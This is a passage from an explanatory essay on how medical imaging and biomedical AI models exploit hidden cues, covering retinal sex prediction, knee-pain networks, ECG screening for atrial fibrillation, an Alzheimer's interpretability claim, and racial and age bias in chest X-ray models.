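The link with height disappears within each sex. Men are taller and have lower scores, which is enough to produce the correlation of −0.40 in the whole group. Eye length is still weakly linked to the index, but a correlation of 0.12 accounts for only about 1.5% of the index's variation. In men, even that link did not persist once the analysis included the individual measurements.

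Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, found the same pattern for smoking. Smokers had more masculine retinas overall, but 69.5% of the men smoked and only 15.1% of the women, and there was no reliable difference within either sex. Women with high blood pressure or diabetes had slightly more feminine retinas than other women. However, only 27 women had diabetes, and in a regression that included sex, age, smoking and both diseases, only sex was still associated with the index. The researchers also speculate, without data on occupations, that men in mostly female professions such as nursing may have more feminine retinas.

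Eye length may matter more for the vessel features that Delavari's team found. On Kumejima, men's eyes averaged 23.71 mm long and women's 23.28 mm, a difference of nearly 2%. A camera with a fixed angle of view covers a patch of retina about 2% wider in the longer eye, with about 4% more area. If vessels are equally dense in both sexes, men's photographs will contain about 4% more branches and, measured in pixels, about 2% more total vessel length. The confirmed differences in Vancouver were 5% for branches, 5% for nodes and 2% for length. Delavari's team scaled some measurements by the distance from the optic disc to the fovea, but apparently not the vessel counts and lengths. The differences may therefore reflect men's slightly larger eyes rather than more branched vessels. This is a rough calculation that compares two populations, but measuring eye length would be a simple way to check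 it.

### The part that remains unexplained

People trained on the features reach about 66%, and the hand-measured features about 0.80. The Google model reaches 0.97. The rule for adding independent cues, under which the squares of $\Phi^{-1}(A)$ add up, gives a rough idea of how much is missing. If the known features have an AUC of $A$, the rest of the model's cue must have an AUC of

$$A_{\text{rest}}=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\Phi^{-1}(0.97)^2-\Phi^{-1}(A)^2}\right)$$

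| Known part | AUC of the known part | Share of the total | AUC of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| What trained people can see | 0.66 | 5% | 0.97 |
| The 42 hand-measured features | 0.80 | 21% | 0.95 |

So a network that used none of the features people have learned to see could still score almost 0.97. The calculation assumes the cues are independent and ignores differences between the datasets, so the percentages are approximate. But the size of the gap does not depend much on those details.

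We therefore can't infer much about the rest of the cue from biological findings about the known part. The rest could be anatomy nobody has measured or many differences too small to notice one at a time, and it could include an acquisition artefact. Yamashita's group favours many small differences, because their regression improved when they added measurements that did not differ significantly on their own. It would be a serious mistake to explain a fifth of a model's cue and then describe the model as explained.

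### Generating images that exaggerate the cue

Another approach is to make the cue stronger until people can see it. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* defines a counterfactual image as an artificial version of a real image, with minimal, realistic changes that make a classifier change its decision. People can then compare the two images side by side to look for what changed the decision.

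Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, made the cues used by image classifiers visible for photographs of the outside of the eye, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. They first trained a classifier to predict a trait such as sex, race or high blood pressure. They then trained an image generator, StylEx, to find separate visual attributes that influence the classifier and show each one in pictures. A panel with technical, medical and social expertise reviewed each attribute and discussed why it might be linked to the trait.

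The mixed panel is a sensible precaution. If eyelashes darken in the generated pictures as the score for "female" rises, an ophthalmologist might look for a medical explanation, while someone else on the panel would recognise mascara. Lang and colleagues report that the process revealed associations that technical or clinical experts would probably have missed on their own. The review *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)* notes that the method is not designed to infer causes, and that social and cultural factors can complicate the interpretation.

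A generator may also change faint pixel patterns when it changes something visible. If the classifier's score then rises, the faint patterns may be responsible, even though the panel describes only the visible change. Researchers can test for this by making the visible change by hand in real photographs and checking whether the score still rises.

*Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) used generated faces to study how judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, decide whether to jail defendants before trial. A network given only the defendant's mug shot accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions. According to an earlier version of the work, *Algorithmic Behavioral Science*, the photographs remained highly predictive after controls for race, skin colour, demographics and the facial features psychologists had studied.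 People who looked at the same mug shots and guessed who would be jailed did significantly worse than the algorithm.

To find the cue, the researchers used a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, which trains the first to make convincing faces. They altered faces to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail and asked people to describe the differences. More than 30% of participants described one group of faces as "well groomed", according to an account from Bocconi University. A heavy face also emerged as a feature. Both features were related to the judges' decisions beyond the factors already known.

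Ludwig and Mullainathan had a more direct check than medical researchers usually do, because they were explaining a human decision and the judge could see the defendant. Once they had named a feature, they could test it against the judges' decisions without relying on the network. But a named feature can still be a proxy. A homeless defendant may look less well groomed, for example, and the judge may be responding to the lack of an address in the file instead. Ludwig and Mullainathan fairly describe their procedure as a way to generate hypotheses.

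### Letting software write the description

People can compare only a limited number of images, so some researchers have automated this step too. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, describe a system that compares two large sets of chest X-rays and lists findings that are more common in the first. It draws 20 images from each set, writes a caption for each image, and gives the images and captions to a language model, which proposes differences. A second model then scores each proposed difference $c$ on all the images:

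$$s_c=\mathbb{E}_{x\in A}\,v(x,c)-\mathbb{E}_{x\in B}\,v(x,c)$$

Here $v(x,c)$ measures how well image $x$ matches the text of $c$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a set. If "enlarged heart" has an average match of 0.30 with the images in set A and 0.24 with those in set B, its score is 0.06. The system returns the highest-scoring phrases to the language model for another round, together with close-ups of the regions that seem to support them.

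Shen and colleagues tested RadDiff on a benchmark they built from 57 pairs of image sets, with known differences that radiologists had approved. RadDiff ranked the right description first 47% of the time, compared with 2% for the general-purpose system on which it was based. On the hardest pairs, the figure was 23%. These figures give half credit for partial matches, so the share of exact answers may be lower. The team sorted the X-rays into sets by searching radiologists' written reports, so every difference in the benchmark was one that radiologists could already see and name. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how well RadDiff finds cues that radiologists can't see.

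The team then used RadDiff to study how a model predicts race from X-rays. They trained a classifier on 15,000 X-rays, with 5,000 each from White, Asian and Black patients. It was about 75% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing. They kept only the images for which the classifier gave a probability above 0.95, then used RadDiff to compare those of White and Asian patients. For White patients, it listed implanted ports for giving drugs, breathing tubes and large hernias. For Asian patients, seven of the top ten differences described normal findings such as well-expanded lungs. Shen and colleagues conclude that models predict race largely from non-biological confounders, including differences in how hospitals acquire images.

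The evidence for this conclusion is weak. RadDiff compared two sets of images but did not test whether removing a port or a tube would change the classifier's prediction. A port is also a sign of treatment, not of how staff took the X-ray. The images were those the classifier was most sure of, so even a correct description might not apply to the rest. The team matched patients by age and sex in the pneumonia study but trained the race classifier on an unstratified dataset. Hernias and overinflated lungs are more common in older people, so the list may partly describe a difference in age.

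The lists are not consistent either. The full list for Asian patients, in the appendix, includes more frequent mentions of breathing tubes and catheters, which RadDiff had also associated with White patients. It lists both small collapsed lungs and cases without a collapsed lung as more common. The earlier tests on Boston X-rays suggest that disease is not the main cue, since networks could still identify race with an AUC of at least 0.91 in patients whose images showed no disease.

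Janizek and colleagues developed visual concept ranking, a method for examining models that take images and text and give written answers. A separate model scores how well each image matches each of about 20,000 common English words, plus a list of medical terms. For each word or term, a regression finds the direction in the target model's internal activity that goes with higher scores. The method then calculates how much the target model's answer would change if its activity moved slightly in that direction.

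The team tested visual concept ranking on artificial pictures, where they could measure each feature's true effect. In one test, a feature went with one answer during training but with the opposite answer in the pictures used for the audit. Visual concept ranking gave the correct direction of the feature's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that only looked for correlations between visual features and the model's answers. Visual concept ranking failed on features that depended on position, such as left or right, for which a saliency map works well. It also needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies rarely give for commercial models.

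When photographs of skin lesions matched the words "tattoo" or "purpura" (a purple rash), the model predicted a higher chance of cancer. The team looked at the best-matching images and found blue and purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark a lesion before a biopsy. They then added similar marks to generated pictures of plain skin, and the predicted chance of cancer rose, though for lighter skin this depended on the prompt. RadDiff's findings about race lack this kind of check. The skin-lesion check was possible because ink is visible, so a person could correct the label and draw the marks.

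Nobody can make that correction for an invisible cue. When Gichoya's team removed everything except fine patterns from chest X-rays, networks could still predict race from images that radiologists did not recognise as X-rays. A list of English words is unlikely to name such a pattern. A method that searches only named concepts would return whichever concept happened to correlate with the pattern, and the result would look like an explanation.

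## Checking a cue against outcomes and experiments

Researchers can check whether a model's predictions are correct even when nobody can name the cue it uses. They can compare the predictions with evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the image, such as the patient's own report, an illness that appears later, or a measurement from another instrument.

### Training on pain instead of radiologists' grades

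Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on a scale that researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. Their pain may have causes outside the knee, such as stress, or their knees may have damage that the grades leave out. A model trained to reproduce the grades could not show which explanation is right, because it would also miss any such damage.

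In 2021, Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Stanford and Microsoft Research, and four colleagues instead trained a network to predict the pain that patients reported in each knee. The pain score runs from 0 to 100, and lower numbers mean worse pain. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, the same collection from which Hill's team "predicted" beer drinking. The team used 2,877 patients for training and tuning and kept 1,295 others for the final test. To measure the gap between two groups of patients, they fitted the regression

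$$\text{pain}=a+b\cdot\text{group}+c\cdot\text{severity}$$

Here $b$ is the gap that remains between patients whose knee damage is equally severe. The team estimated $b$ once using the radiologists' grade to measure severity and once using the network's score.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | After adjusting for the grade | After adjusting for the network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 |
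| Income below and above $50,000 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 |

The grades accounted for 9% of the racial gap, and the network's score accounted for 43%. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, presented this as a definitive answer to whether the pain comes from the knee. Pierson's team wrote more cautiously that the result needs validation in other populations and that they could not tell which features of the knee the network uses.

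### Whether the knee model detects damage

The network's score explained 16% of the variation in pain between patients ($R^2=0.16$), compared with 10% for the grades. The beer result shows how little 16% proves in this collection. For a yes-or-no trait that splits patients into two equal groups, and with bell-shaped scores, an AUC of 0.73 means that the group averages differ by

$$d=\sqrt2\;\Phi^{-1}(0.73)=0.87$$

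standard deviations. The score then explains $d^2/(d^2+4)$ of the variation in the trait, which is also 16%. The case for knee damage therefore depends on the team's further checks.

The most useful check was to train on four of the five recruitment sites and test on the fifth, repeating this for each site. The average $R^2$ was 0.13, still above the 0.10 for the grades, and the score accounted for 31% of the racial gap, compared with 7% for the grades. A cue found at only one site could not explain these results, but a confounder common to all five could.

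The team also added possible confounders to the regression, including site, visit, age, sex, body-mass index, past injuries and drinking habits. The weight on the network's score fell only from 0.94 to 0.77. When they added 19 features that radiologists record, such as bony spurs, the weight did not fall. The network was therefore predicting pain from something outside the standard reading. Patients whose scores were one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits, after adjusting for their initial pain. A lasting confounder such as poverty could also produce this result.

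The team also cited a heat map highlighting the joint as evidence that the result was not an artefact. But a model can use the wrong feature within the right region, as *Mask of Truth* found with retinal photographs.

The 43% raises a separate problem, because a network that recognised race would also shrink the racial gap. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two groups' average scores, the regression gives

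$$\text{total gap}=b+c\,\Delta$$

so adjusting for the score removes $c\,\Delta$ points, here 10.6 − 6.1 = 4.5. The difference $\Delta$ could arise because Black patients have worse knees. It could also arise because the network recognises Black patients and predicts more pain for them, as their reports in the training data would teach it to do.

Pierson's team showed that the score still predicts pain within each racial group, so the network detects more than race. This does not show where $\Delta$ comes from. A network could measure real damage and then subtract five points from every Black patient's score. The subtraction would not change how it ranks patients within each group, so it would still pass the check, but the five points would be mistaken for knee damage.

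One of the team's experiments gives a rough idea of how much race recognition could matter. They trained a network without any Black patients, so it could not learn that Black patients report more pain. It reduced the racial gap by about a fifth, 2.3 times as much as the grades did. Networks trained on equally large mixed groups averaged 4.9 times the grades' reduction. The team's explanation is that a mixed group teaches the network about more kinds of damage, but learning to recognise race would have the same effect, so a fifth is the safer estimate. Race recognition is somewhat less likely here because Gichoya's team mentioned a knee-grading model that could not identify race.

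Surgery could provide a more direct test, because replacing the joint should relieve pain that comes from it. If surgeons used the network's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. The team calls this analysis speculative because it did not observe surgeons' decisions. If the newly eligible patients gained as much from surgery as those with high grades, the network would have detected real damage in the knee, or at least pain that knee surgery can treat.

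### Atrial fibrillation in a normal-looking trace

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers, the atria, that can cause blood clots and strokes. It often comes and goes, and an electrocardiogram (ECG), a ten-second recording of the heart's electrical activity, shows it only during an episode. Attia, Noseworthy and colleagues (2019), in *An artificial intelligence-enabled ECG algorithm for the identification of patients*, trained a network to tell from a normal-looking ECG whether the patient has atrial fibrillation at other times. The label came from other recordings of the same patient, on which the irregular rhythm is plain to see, so it didn't depend on a cardiologist finding anything in the normal ECG.

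The ECGs came from 180,922 patients at the Mayo Clinic. The AUC was 0.87 on 36,280 patients held out of training. At the chosen cut-off, the network flagged 79.0% of patients with atrial fibrillation and cleared 79.5% of the others. Only 8.4% of patients had a recorded case, so about a quarter of those the network flagged had one. The team points out that some of the rest may have had undetected atrial fibrillation.

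Attia and colleagues suggest that scarring, enlarged muscle cells and enlarged chambers precede the arrhythmia and alter the ECG slightly. They do not test this, and their data allow other explanations. In 55.7% of the patients with atrial fibrillation, the normal ECG was recorded within a week of the first abnormal one, sometimes after it. Some of these patients may already have been taking drugs for atrial fibrillation, and the same group had already trained networks to detect the level of such drugs from an ECG. A model that detected the treatment would score well here but be useless for screening. Age is another likely proxy, since older people have far more atrial fibrillation, and the article does not compare the network with a model given only age and sex.

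### Monitoring the patients the model flagged

In a prospective study, researchers record the prediction first and then wait for the outcome. *Artificial intelligence-guided screening for atrial fibrillation using electrocardiogram during sinus rhythm* (Noseworthy et al., 2022) reports one such study of 1,003 people, with an average age of 74, who had risk factors for stroke but no known atrial fibrillation. The model sorted them into high and low risk using an ECG from routine care, and they then wore a heart monitor for an average of 22 days.

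The monitors found atrial fibrillation in 48 of the 633 high-risk patients (7.6%) and 6 of the 370 low-risk patients (1.6%). Finding one case therefore took about 13 monitors in the high-risk group and 62 in the low-risk group. Since none of the participants had a diagnosis, the model could not have been detecting treatment for atrial fibrillation. Ruling this out is the main advantage of prospective follow-up over archived data, where the model's input may already contain traces of the diagnosis.

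The model separated patients less sharply than it had in the archive. One way to compare the two studies is the odds ratio, which divides the odds of disease among flagged patients by the odds among the rest. In the trial it was

$$\frac{48/585}{6/364}=4.98$$

with a 95% confidence interval from 2.11 to 11.75. In the 2019 test, the figures of 79.0% and 79.5% imply an odds ratio of about 14.6, above the top of that interval. The cut-offs may have differed. But some fall is to be expected if the model relied partly on age or treatment, because everyone in the trial was at risk of stroke, most were old, and none had a diagnosis.

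The team also compared participants with eligible patients who had not enrolled. It paired people with the same estimated probability of enrolling, calculated from their records, and followed both groups for a median of about ten months.

| Model's rating | Diagnosed under usual care | Diagnosed with monitoring | Extra diagnoses per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 3.6% | 10.6% | 7.0 |
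| Low risk | 0.9% | 2.4% | 1.5 |

Monitoring roughly tripled the number of diagnoses in both groups, so the increase comes from the monitors. The model identified the patients among whom monitors would find the most cases. Pairing patients can only balance the characteristics in their records, and people who volunteer to wear a monitor may differ in other ways.

A clinic with a limited number of monitors could reasonably use the model on this evidence, but the result doesn't show what the model detects. The odds ratio was calculated from raw counts, without adjustment for age, so a model that only estimated age might have produced part of it. The review *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular diseases* reports that an ECG network improved on CHARGE-AF, a clinical risk score for atrial fibrillation, in three groups of patients followed for five years. This suggests that such networks detect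 more than the obvious risk factors, but many different cues could explain the improvement.

*AI‐ECG for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, a small Japanese study, offers a partial check from another country. It followed 362 people who came for health examinations and wore a monitor for seven days, of whom 11 had atrial fibrillation. The odds of atrial fibrillation were 9.36 times as high among people whose ECG the software did not rate as low risk as among the rest. The higher-risk group included people whose ECG already showed an abnormal rhythm, so the software had nothing hidden to detect in them. Without them, the odds ratio was 4.89, almost the same as in the American trial, but with so few cases the interval ran from 0.88 to 27.1, which includes no effect.

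### Whether the prediction helps patients

The Mayo Clinic's *AI-guided screening uses ECG data to detect a hidden risk factor* said that the strategy could prevent stroke and death in millions of patients, but the trial did not measure whether anyone avoided a stroke. Noseworthy told Medical Xpress (2022) that researchers still had to show that patients whose atrial fibrillation is found by screening benefit from treatment. This matters because anticoagulants, which prevent clots, also cause bleeding. The developers also have a commercial interest, since the Mayo Clinic and a partner have licensed the algorithm to the company Anumana, according to Cardiac Rhythm News' *AI algorithm identifies hidden AF cases in screening study*.

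A randomised trial can answer this question. Researchers assign people by chance to screening or usual care, which balances all confounders on average, including unknown ones. Any difference in strokes beyond what chance would produce must then come from the offer of screening and the treatment that follows.

Results for screening without AI are discouraging so far. *Effect of Screening for Undiagnosed Atrial Fibrillation on Stroke Prevention* (2024) reported that screening had found more cases in randomised trials, but that no study had shown it reduced strokes. In a trial reported in 2025, researchers posted ECG patches to about 2,500 older people at raised risk of stroke and compared them with a similar number who received none. After two and a half years, 6.8% of the screened group and 5.4% of the others had a record of atrial fibrillation. The screened group had 69 strokes and the other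 group had 64.

This trial could hardly have detected a benefit. The patches led to 36 more diagnoses. Even if one in ten of those people would otherwise have had a stroke, and treatment prevented all of those strokes, there would have been only about four fewer. A model that concentrates monitoring on likely cases would make any benefit easier to detect.

Cardiac Rhythm News' *AI-driven analysis finds no link between AF burden and stroke risk* (2026) describes an analysis of patients whose atrial fibrillation had been detected by a pacemaker or similar device. Those who spent more time in atrial fibrillation had no more strokes than those who spent less. A model could therefore correctly identify people with brief, hidden episodes of atrial fibrillation and still not help them.

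A successful trial would also leave the cue unidentified, because researchers would have randomised the use of the score and not the property that the model detects. The result would be enough for a hospital to decide whether to use the model, but the hospital would still not know when the model might stop working, and a cardiologist would not learn from the trial whether scarring of the atria can be treated before the arrhythmia begins.

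### A second machine and a second instrument

Repeat measurement can show whether a cue belongs to the patient or to the equipment. Researchers record the same person twice, a few minutes apart, on machines from different manufacturers. The person's age, illnesses and anatomy stay the same, so any change in the model's score comes from the machine or from random variation. With many people and several machines, the share of the score's variation that belongs to the person is

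$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{person}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{person}}+\sigma^2_{\text{machine}}+\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is the variance from that source. For the model in the two-clinic example, which detects only the camera, the share would be zero. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on software for finding shortcuts, lists the identity of the scanner among the cues that hip-fracture models could exploit.

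This test would be easy and informative for the ECG model, because all the ECGs in the 2019 study were recorded on one make of machine. But as with the repeated retinal photographs, a high share would not rule out a score that tracked only age.

To find out which property of the person is responsible, researchers have to measure the suspected property with an instrument that does not supply the model's input. Attia and colleagues cite a study in which doctors examined the heart with an ultrasound probe in the gullet. In nearly a quarter of the patients, a small pouch of the left atrium was fibrillating although the ECG looked normal. A direct experiment would be to compare the atria of flagged and unflagged people of the same age, using an examiner who does not know who was flagged. A review from January 2026, *Artificial Intelligence–driven Detection, Mapping, and Personalized Therapy for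 Atrial Fibrillation*, still calls the idea that diseased atria leave a trace in the normal ECG an "underlying premise".

For 22% of the observations, Pierson's team also had radiologists' readings of a knee MRI, which shows cartilage and bone marrow that an X-ray does not. A summary of those readings explained 14% of the variation in pain, while the network's score, computed from the X-ray alone, explained 20% on the same observations. Adjusting for the MRI summary accounted for 2% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 52% for the network's score.

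So the MRI, though more detailed, did not reveal the damage that the network is supposed to detect. The MRI summary had only ten yes-or-no findings and may have been too coarse to show it. Still, if visible damage caused the extra pain, one would expect the MRI to account for more than 2% of the gap.

### An Alzheimer's cue found inside a model

Researchers have recently started looking for new biological signals in the internal calculations of models trained on biological data. A prominent claim comes from Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work, and Prima Mente, which built the model Pleiades. Prima Mente trained Pleiades on 1.9 trillion units of DNA data, then adapted it to detect Alzheimer's disease from the DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood. This second step used data from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

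Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the company looked for the cue. Small classifiers trained on the internal numbers of the model, Pleiades, could recover each DNA fragment's length and its methylation, a chemical marking of the DNA. Pleiades therefore encodes both properties, but this didn't show that it uses either to detect Alzheimer's. Goodfire then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. It estimated how much the prediction would change if each feature changed slightly. Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length. This was surprising because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation.

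Fragment length can be measured directly, so Goodfire could test it without Pleiades. It calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome. From these 2,478 candidates, it kept 11 that it selected consistently when it resampled the 81 people. A logistic regression on these 11 then predicted the disease in 25 people from a separate study.

| Information used | AUC on the 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
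|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

Goodfire concludes that fragment length carries over to new patients better than the other two kinds of information, but the intervals overlap too much to establish this with only 25 people. Resampling also cannot remove coincidences specific to the original 81 people, because every resample draws on the same group. Only the result for the separate study guards against those coincidences, and its interval begins just above chance.

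The signal could be an acquisition artefact even though the data are not images. If a blood sample stands too long before processing, white cells burst and release long pieces of DNA, so fragment lengths could differ between patients and healthy volunteers because staff handled their samples differently. Goodfire reduced this risk by ranking each person's regions against one another instead of using absolute values. This removes a shift common to all regions, but not one that affects some more than others. The classifier did no better than chance on people with Parkinson's disease (0.51), which suggests that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, but the same result would occur if staff in the Parkinson's study had handled all the samples alike.

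Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect a confounder and that establishing a biological mechanism requires experiments, but on its *Life Sciences* marketing page it calls the result "the first major finding in the natural sciences" obtained by reverse-engineering a foundation model.

All the results above, including the confirmation, come from the two companies that made the discovery, and Goodfire describes its scientists as embedded in Prima Mente's team. At the time of its report, Goodfire was still validating the signal in larger groups. Outside laboratories could check the signal without Pleiades, because sequencing the DNA in a blood sample gives the fragment lengths directly. They could collect new samples, handle those from patients and volunteers identically, and measure the 11 features Goodfire chose rather than selecting new ones.

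## When a diagnostic model uses a patient's race, sex or age

A cue can reflect a real difference between patients and still be the wrong basis for a diagnosis. Much of the research on this problem responds to *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, which trained networks on 707,626 chest X-rays from three public collections. The networks learned to detect diseases and to label an image "no finding" if it showed none. A group's underdiagnosis rate is the share of its sick patients whose X-rays the model labels "no finding".

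In the Boston collection, the models more often called sick patients healthy if they were women, under 20, Black or Hispanic, or on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. The models also raised fewer false alarms in these groups. A model that was just less accurate for them would have made more errors of both kinds, so the researchers concluded that the models leaned towards calling these patients healthy. A smaller collection from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) showed the opposite pattern for sex and age, which the researchers attributed partly to small numbers. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* later found the same tendency in a newer kind of model, with larger gaps between groups than radiologists showed.

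### How a real difference can mislead a model

Since networks can recognise race in X-rays, a model might be using race to decide who is ill. Suppose that a share $\pi_g$ of the patients in group $g$ have fluid around the lungs, and that an image like the one in question is $L$ times as common among patients with fluid as among those without. Then, for a patient from that group,

$$\text{odds of fluid}=\frac{\pi_g}{1-\pi_g}\times L$$

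In the Boston collection, 27% of images from White patients show fluid, compared with 16% of those from Black patients. For an ambiguous image with $L=3$, the formula gives a 53% chance of fluid for a White patient and 36% for a Black patient. With a cut-off at 50%, a model that recognised race and had learned these rates would flag only the White patient.

The cue in this example is real, and using it would make the model more accurate in Boston. But the model would miss more of the Black patients who do have fluid. The rates also depend on which patients a hospital chooses to X-ray, so the adjustment would not carry over to other hospitals. At Stanford, the shares with fluid are 41% for White patients and 33% for Black patients, so the starting odds for Black patients are about 0.7 times those for White patients, compared with about 0.5 in Boston.

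### How much of the gap comes from the patients

A difference in error rates does not show that a model uses race. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) raised this objection soon after the original study, and Glocker and colleagues tested it on the Boston and Stanford X-rays. They drew new test sets from the original ones, repeating some images, so that the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same rates of disease. These are the Boston results:

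| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients labelled "no finding", original test set | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| Sick patients labelled "no finding", balanced test set | 20% | 19% | 21% |

The gap disappeared at Stanford. Black patients in both collections were younger than White patients on average, and the model's features for younger patients were closer to its features for healthy patients. The model will therefore miss more of the illness in a younger group, even if it cannot recognise race.

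Glocker and colleagues also ran a model trained at Stanford, where clear X-rays are about equally common in every racial group, on the Boston patients' X-rays. It missed illness in 19% of White and 25% of Black patients, the same rates as the Boston model. The gap seems to come from the patients in the test rather than from something the Boston model learned about race.

This explanation doesn't remove the harm, because a hospital treats its actual patients, not a balanced test set. A sick Black patient in Boston was still more likely to be told that nothing was wrong. Balancing the test set also can't correct wrong labels. Software extracted the labels from radiology reports, so if radiologists missed illness more often in some groups, the labels would contain the same mistakes.

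One gap remained after the balancing. Among patients who had fluid, the model detected it in 72% of Black patients and 78% of White patients at Stanford. In Boston the figures were 80% and 85%, but there the model also raised fewer false alarms for Black patients (16% against 22%). The odds formula predicts this combination for a model that uses race, but it could also arise if Black patients' X-rays looked clearer for some other reason.

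### Recovering race from a model that never learned it

Gichoya's team tested whether a disease model encoded race by freezing the model and training a new final layer to predict race. A positive result shows that the model encodes race, but not that it uses race to diagnose disease. Suppose a network adds two features to get its disease score. A patient with features 3 and 1 and another with features 1 and 3 both score 4. A new layer that subtracts the second feature from the first would give 2 for one patient and −2 for the other. If the sign of that difference matched race, the new layer could identify race perfectly, even though the network's diagnoses did not depend on it.

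Glocker and colleagues ran the same test on three networks that had little or no opportunity to learn about race. One was trained only on White patients, one was trained only on everyday photographs, and one was untrained, with random parameters. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing each racial group from the rest in the Stanford data.

| Source of the features | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
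| Disease model, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained network | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A network that had never processed an X-ray gave the same result as the disease model. So a high score on this test is not evidence that a model uses race, though a low score would be good evidence that it does not.

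The team then trained one network to predict disease, sex and race together. It detected disease about as well as the ordinary model, which suggests that race added nothing useful. The two would also perform similarly if the ordinary model already detected race, but the new final layer had recovered race from that model with an AUC about 0.17 lower than the combined network's. In both networks, the main feature direction separating sick from healthy patients did not separate the racial groups. Statistical tests did find a link between being Black and the output for fluid, the one diagnosis where a gap remained. The team found no strong evidence that the models use race, but cautioned that its methods could miss a weak dependence.

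### Turning the encoding up and down

An experiment gives better evidence than inspecting a finished model. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect fluid in NIH chest X-rays and gave each one a second output layer that predicted age. During training, they multiplied the corrections from this layer by a chosen number before passing them back to the shared layers. A positive number pushed the network to encode age more strongly, and a negative number pushed it to discard age. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings, producing 125 networks that differed mainly in how well they encoded age.

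They next measured how unfair each network was, defined as how much its rates of correct detections and false alarms changed with the patient's age. Unfairness should rise with the strength of the age encoding if the networks rely on age, and stay the same if the encoding is incidental. Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment on data selected to strengthen the link between age and fluid, and on data with that link removed. They also ran the experiment for race in the Stanford X-rays and for age in photographs of skin conditions. In the table, a positive correlation means that networks with stronger encoding were less fair.

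| Diagnosis | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and unfairness | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid, original data | Age | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Fluid, age linked to disease | Age | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Fluid, link removed | Age | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 | below 0.001 |
| Acne | Age | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The fluid results show that how strongly a network encodes age is, by itself, a poor guide to whether it uses age in its diagnosis. Some networks trained on the linked data and some trained on the balanced data could estimate age equally well, to within about nine years. Error rates changed by 47% per decade of age in the networks trained on the linked data, but by 1.6% in those trained on the balanced data.

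Brown and colleagues present acne as a case where something other than a shortcut makes a model unfair. Acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the model encoded age strongly, and it detected acne much less well in older patients. Yet changing how strongly the model encoded age made no statistically significant difference to this gap. This is less convincing than it looks, because the correlation for acne (0.18) is almost the same as the one for fluid in the original data (0.22), which the team counts as a shortcut. Each figure comes from at most 125 networks, too few to distinguish the two statistically. The p-values also depend on how many networks the researchers trained, so a few dozen more could have made the acne result statistically significant.

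Unfairness can have other causes. A disease may look different in different groups, or a group may have too few examples or worse labels. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, found that the make-up of the data was the most commonly reported source of bias, accounting for 38% of the instances it counted. That figure measures how often researchers name this cause, not how much unfairness it produces.

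### Encoding and fairness across thousands of models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for the same relationship on a larger scale in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, varying the diagnosis, the attribute, the training method and its settings. For each model they measured how well a new final layer could predict the attribute. They also measured the fairness gap, which is the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients the model missed. The gap between the youngest and oldest adults was as large as 30 percentage points.

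Yang and colleagues found that models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have wider gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and the "no finding" label, 0.71 for race and fluid, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lung. These correlations are much stronger than most of those Brown and colleagues found, but they are weaker evidence that the encoding causes the gaps. Yang and colleagues did not change the encoding alone, so another difference between the models, such as the training settings, could have affected both. They also measured the gaps on the hospital's ordinary mix of patients, and Glocker's balanced test sets had shown that such a mix can produce a gap even when a model does not use race.

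The two studies are compatible. Among models trained for the same diagnosis on the same collection, those that encode a patient's race, sex or age more strongly tend to be less fair. This pattern does not hold between models trained on different collections, because an attribute that does not vary with the disease in the training data does not help a model predict the disease.

### Removing the attribute and changing hospitals

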